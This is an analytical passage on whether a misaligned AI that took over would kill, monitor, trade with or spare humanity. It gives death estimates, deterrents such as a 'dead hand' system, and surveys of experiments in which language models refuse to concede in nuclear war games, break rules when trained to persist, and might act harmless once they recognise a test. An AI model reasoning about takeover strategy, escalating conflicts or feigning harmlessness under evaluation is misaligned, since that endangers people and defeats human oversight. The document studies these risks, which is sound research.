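Levin expects people to fight back if an AI's industry is ruining their planet. He argued in 2026 that either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions but the survivors are harmless enough for it to leave alone.

Levin also thinks that societies protect people well until their defences fail, and then hardly at all. Hospitals keep most patients alive in a pandemic until they run out of beds and drugs. Deaths can then rise more than tenfold. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

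He gives these chances for what happens with superintelligent AI:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 per cent of people die | 63% |
| Between 1 and 99 per cent die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny remnant lives on in something like a zoo | 29% |

Levin's estimates imply that about 89 per cent of people would die if an AI took over, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of about half. The 89 per cent figure is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, which counts the last two outcomes as takeovers and assumes that the middle one kills half of humanity on average.

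If Levin is right, an AI is unlikely to tire of a war halfway through and leave a battered humanity behind. But wars between people often end in the middle of his range. Japan lost roughly 4 per cent of its population in the Second World War and then surrendered. The survivors lived because the United States accepted the surrender and trusted that it could keep Japan disarmed. The comparison with airliners leaves out the victor's decision to stop, which has no equivalent in a plane crash. Levin's middle outcome is as unlikely as he thinks only if an AI has no safe way to accept a surrender.

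Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests carefully. He thinks that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or deliberately malicious character. An AI like that would not stop fighting merely because the war no longer benefited it, and might keep killing even at great harm to itself.

### Watching, trading and drawing a border

An AI that feared a rival could watch humans instead of killing them. The commenter who proposed several AI guards per person added that the guards could run the water and power supplies. The AI might not need to watch everyone, because training a powerful rival takes many chips and a lot of electricity. It could concentrate on chip factories and data centres, but would have to search more widely if people learned to build powerful AIs with less equipment.

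Soares objects that killing people would be easier than monitoring them reliably. This objection is strongest for an AI that has just won control and could not survive one mistake. Even if monitoring worked, it would be closer to a light occupation than to a withdrawal, because the AI would decide what the surviving humans could build.

Salib and Goldstein prefer trade. They would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then earn computing power by, for example, inventing a vaccine. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would lose all future deals if they went to war. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack.

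That calculation does not account for impatience. With 100 trades a year, an AI with a discount rate above about 6 per cent a year would still prefer the attack. Even a patient AI should attack if it expects humans to attack first, so although trade makes peace possible in this model, each side still has to believe that the other wants peace.

Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of that conflict will go on having things to sell each other, whereas an AI might eventually need nothing from humans.

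Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could hire people even if it did every job better, just as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that would take the lawyer half an hour. They accept that this fails if keeping the worker alive uses up something the AI is short of, such as energy, and that trade can't restrain an AI so strong that it could win while losing almost nothing.

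Mohseni shows that being slightly useful to an AI wouldn't be enough to protect humans' standard of living. An AI that doesn't care about people, and would lose 10 per cent of its output without them, has no reason to leave them more than 10 per cent of the resources. If they need 15 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, trade alone can't maintain that standard. If they could also destroy 8 per cent of the AI's output in a war, it might leave them up to 18 per cent. But as the AI's output grew, the damage they could do would shrink as a share of it.

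Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. This would create a border where none exists now, and each side could see whether the other had crossed it. The border would not stop the AI from growing stronger or humans from building a rival on their side, so he also proposes limits on how fast AI improves. An AI that expected to become much stronger would give up a great deal by accepting those limits.

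### Costly to subdue but no threat

An AI's weariness would protect humans best if they were hard to subdue and harmless when left alone, as the Algerians, Vietnamese and Afghans were. Humans facing an AI would find it hard to be both, because the engineers, factories and weapons that would make them hard to subdue could also help them attack the AI or build a rival.

Much depends on whether the burden of the war or the threat from humans falls faster as the AI grows. In the invented example below, both are percentages of everything the AI hopes to achieve. The example ignores the value of Earth and the risk of losing the war, and assumes that victory would end the threat completely.

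| Human industry compared with the AI's | Cost of war | Threat if it falls quickly | AI's choice | Threat if it never falls | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 50 | Fight | 0.5 | Leave |
| A tenth | 1 | 0.5 | Leave | 0.5 | Leave |
| A hundredth | 0.1 | 0.005 | Leave | 0.5 | Fight |

If the threat humans pose to the AI falls quickly, the AI is most dangerous early on and later has a lasting reason to leave them alone. If the threat never falls, the AI leaves humans alone while a war would use up many of its resources and attacks once a war would use few, much as Britain returned to Sudan.

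There is some reason to expect the threat from undefeated humans to fall. If an AI doubled its industry every year and had a ten-year head start, a rival that grew at the same rate would always be about a thousand times smaller. This fits Christiano's view that an advanced AI civilisation could defend itself using few resources, although he thinks weak AIs might find it hard to be sure of their safety without killing people. However, a rival with a better design could grow faster, and even a small rival might do serious damage by sabotage.

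There could be a stage at which humans were hard to subdue but no real threat to the AI. It would probably come after the AI had spread beyond the reach of human weapons and gained a large lead over any rival, but before it could defeat humans with little effort. That stage might be short. Afterward, humans would be safe only if the threat they still posed was too small to justify even that effort, or if the AI had some other reason to spare them.

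An AI could pass through this stage and still ruin the planet. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. But an AI could harm them without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, which could make humans a threat again.

If there are many AIs, those that leave humans alone also have to survive competition with those that don't. Suppose one kind of AI leaves humans 5 per cent of the resources and a second kind leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Mohseni shows that the second kind will spread unless it can expect to lose at least 5 per cent of its resources to penalties. A 50 per cent chance of being detected and fined a tenth of its resources would be just enough.

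Humans could try to prolong the safe stage by choosing defences that are useless for attack. Shelters and scattered food stores would make humans harder to subdue without endangering an AI that left them alone, whereas a secret project to build a rival AI would endanger it. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy things the AI valued if the AI took over. This would make the AI lose more by going to war and leave a peaceful AI unharmed, provided the system never went off by mistake. If the AI thought this might happen, it would have a reason to attack the system first.

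## How current AI models behave when a contest or task goes badly

Nobody has seen a misaligned AI start a war with humans, so the nearest evidence on whether one would give up comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have put these models in charge of imaginary countries, research budgets and vending machines, and watched what they did when things went wrong.

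A model might stop because continuing is no longer worth it, because it has lost track of the task, or because its training rewarded stopping at that point. De Gaulle left Algeria for the first reason, so an experiment is good evidence about war weariness only if it rules out the other two.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other or copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

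No model chose any of the eight concessions, even the mildest, which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The least aggressive action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included threats as well as strikes.

Payne concludes that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. This is a little too strong, because one move in the game brought the troops back to where they started, which is roughly what the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan in 1989. But the move lasted only one turn, and the contest then went on.

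GPT-5.2's games show that a model can refuse to concede without escalating. When it played a copy of itself, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and escalated far more in them.

Payne's rules made conceding a bad move. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that conceded lost more than one that stood still. Territory decided who won, and a side's lost forces did not count against it, so C in the stopping rule was close to zero. A country had no other use for its effort, so A was zero. Even a model that applied the rule perfectly would therefore have had little reason to concede.

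The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, Payne told the models that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that defeat would end their country's independence. None of the powers that left Algeria, Vietnam or Afghanistan risked losing its own independence.

The sample is also small. Each game had two sides, so there were 42 chances in total for a side to concede. Even if the games were independent, no concessions in 42 chances is compatible with a true concession rate of up to about 7 per cent.

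Earlier war games had similar results, according to Payne's summary. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But these studies mostly used single decisions or very simple games, which can't show whether a model would give up a long contest.

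### Throwing good money after bad

Reluctance to abandon sunk costs helped keep the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and a model trained on human writing might learn the same reluctance. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested for this in 6,500 trials of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They adapted a classic experiment in which people put the most money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves.

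In the simplest version, the model put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. It gave its original choice an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the bad investment, the model gave that division slightly more, $5.2 million, whereas people gave more when the bad choice had been their own.

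The model behaved very differently when it made the decision with another model. After discussion, the pair kept favouring the failing division in 46.2 per cent of trials when one model had the final say, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as equals.

This result needs to be replicated, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of money going to one of the divisions was 46.2 per cent with a single decision-maker, 99.2 per cent with equals, and 48.7 per cent overall. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent.

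Pressure also seemed to affect the model's decisions. In 2,000 trials, it played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so funding it might have been in the executive's interest regardless of what the company had already spent.

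A later experiment found no such habit. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 12 versions of a sunk-cost problem, 160 times each. Past spending never changed its choices by more than 1.9 percentage points, even when the researchers gave it a more agreeable or less agreeable personality.

Both experiments described the past spending to the model in a few sentences. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) came closer to the conditions of a long war by giving search agents a record of searches that had led nowhere. These agents could be less likely to change strategy than agents given an equally long but neutral record, whereas an agent that weighed costs should become more likely to change strategy after repeated failure. The result doesn't prove that the agents were trying to justify past effort, since a language model may also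 continue the pattern in front of it. An AI fighting a long war might persist for either reason, because it would have a very long record of its own failures.

### Running a business for a year

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine for a long time. The individual steps, such as ordering stock or setting a price, were easy, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, sold nothing and tried to close the business. When its account was still charged a daily fee of $2, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. It had tried to close the business because it misunderstood a delivery, though the attempt alone could have looked like a sensible decision to cut its losses.

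The best newer models no longer break down like this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a simulated year, a model starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the leading models kept working at a steady rate all year. Newer models don't always earn more, though. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 over six runs, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3, but Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

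Models can also finish much longer tasks than they could in 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The measure doesn't cover how long a model will keep working on a task that is going badly.

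Neither does a profitable vending machine. Andon Labs tells the models that only their final bank balance counts, and they have no other project to turn to. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to a failing war, because three models each started five real businesses and all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
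| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), all three models did worse than a model that did nothing would have. Astra came closest to doing nothing. It may have seen that the businesses were hopeless and saved its money, or it may have held back because of habits from its training. Faisal reports that it also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which fits the second explanation.

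Inactivity is just as hard to interpret in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Most of the roughly $3,200 lost was spent on running the models, so sleeping saved money, but this doesn't show that they slept for that reason.

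### Losing the thread

An agent can also drift from its goal while it keeps working. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave models one goal for trading simulated stocks and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), but every model drifted to some extent.

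In some runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. The researchers counted it as drift if the agent failed to sell the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal. An AI that drifted in a similar way during a war might keep fighting humans after it had what it needed, even if it had attacked them only as a means to something else.

An agent that has lost track of its work can therefore look determined. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes agents that reread files they have already processed and repeat failed steps. It cites a study in which agents completed 40 to 50 per cent of short web tasks, but less than 10 per cent when the same tasks came in the middle of a long history.

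At other times the agent stops too early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) set 17 models long computing tasks, with runs averaging 89 minutes. The best model passed 28.3 per cent of the tasks, and models that chose to stop early often had not checked whether they were finished. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found that even strong agents had trouble continuing until they had completed a large number of items. These agents were mistaken about their progress, whereas de Gaulle knew that the FLN was still undefeated.

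### Training a model to keep going

Developers can also change how readily a model stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained versions of an agent on example runs of different lengths. Versions trained on the shortest examples gave up too soon, while those trained on the longest went on too long. On one task, an agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took an average of 13 steps. A version trained on examples up to twice as long succeeded in three of eight and took an average of 23 steps. It sometimes broke a working solution by trying to fix a minor fault.

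Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that developers deliberately make agents persistent, which supports Yudkowsky's expectation that companies will favour persistent AIs. They found that persistence raised the rate at which agents broke a documented rule from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. A misaligned AI might therefore keep fighting partly because its developers had trained it to persist at ordinary work.

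### Why role-play is weak evidence

The researchers could not identify any stable aims that the models in these experiments had of their own. The prompts gave the models a character and a goal, and small changes to the prompt produced very different behaviour. The same model cut its losses when it played an investor, but supported a failing division when its character was going through a divorce and had a career at stake. A misaligned AI with stable aims would have the same aims from one situation to the next.

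Whether a model takes part at all can depend on the wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game, all nine models played.

A model that loses an imaginary war also loses nothing it will need afterwards. So Payne's results are weak evidence that an AI would never back down, and o4-mini's sensible investment decisions are equally weak evidence that an AI would back down. These models are also much less capable than the best available at the end of 2026.

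### A stronger experiment

A better test would start by training a model to pursue a known goal and checking that it still did so in many unrelated settings. Researchers would then put the model in a long contest for something that served the goal, where fighting used up resources it could not get back, and give it another project that needed the same resources.

Researchers could calculate in advance when the model should leave. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) did this for a game about filling fishing nets by calculating when persisting and giving up were worth the same. With the numbers used earlier for a colony, the model should leave once the next stretch of fighting adds less than 15 percentage points to its chance of winning. If researchers varied its past spending at random between 0 and 60, that threshold should stay the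 same.

Further changes would help to show why it stopped:

| Change to the experiment | If it weighs costs | If it has lost the thread | If it follows a trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next stretch adds 20 points instead of 10 | Fights instead of leaving | Little change | Little change |
| A short, accurate summary replaces the long record | Little change | Returns to its goal | Little change |
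| More training on long tasks | Little change | Hard to predict | Keeps going for longer |

After the model left, the researchers could weaken its rival to test whether the model still wanted the prize. If it did, it should come back, as Britain did in Sudan.

Researchers could also let the undefeated rival threaten the model's other project. If that project were valuable enough, even a small risk to it should make the model keep fighting. This version would most closely match an AI deciding whether to leave humans alone. Payne's games had a dangerous enemy but no other project, and the business tests had no enemy.

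Running each version about 100 times would show how often the model leaves the contest, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The contest would also have to look like the model's ordinary work, because a model that recognised a test could leave just to appear harmless.
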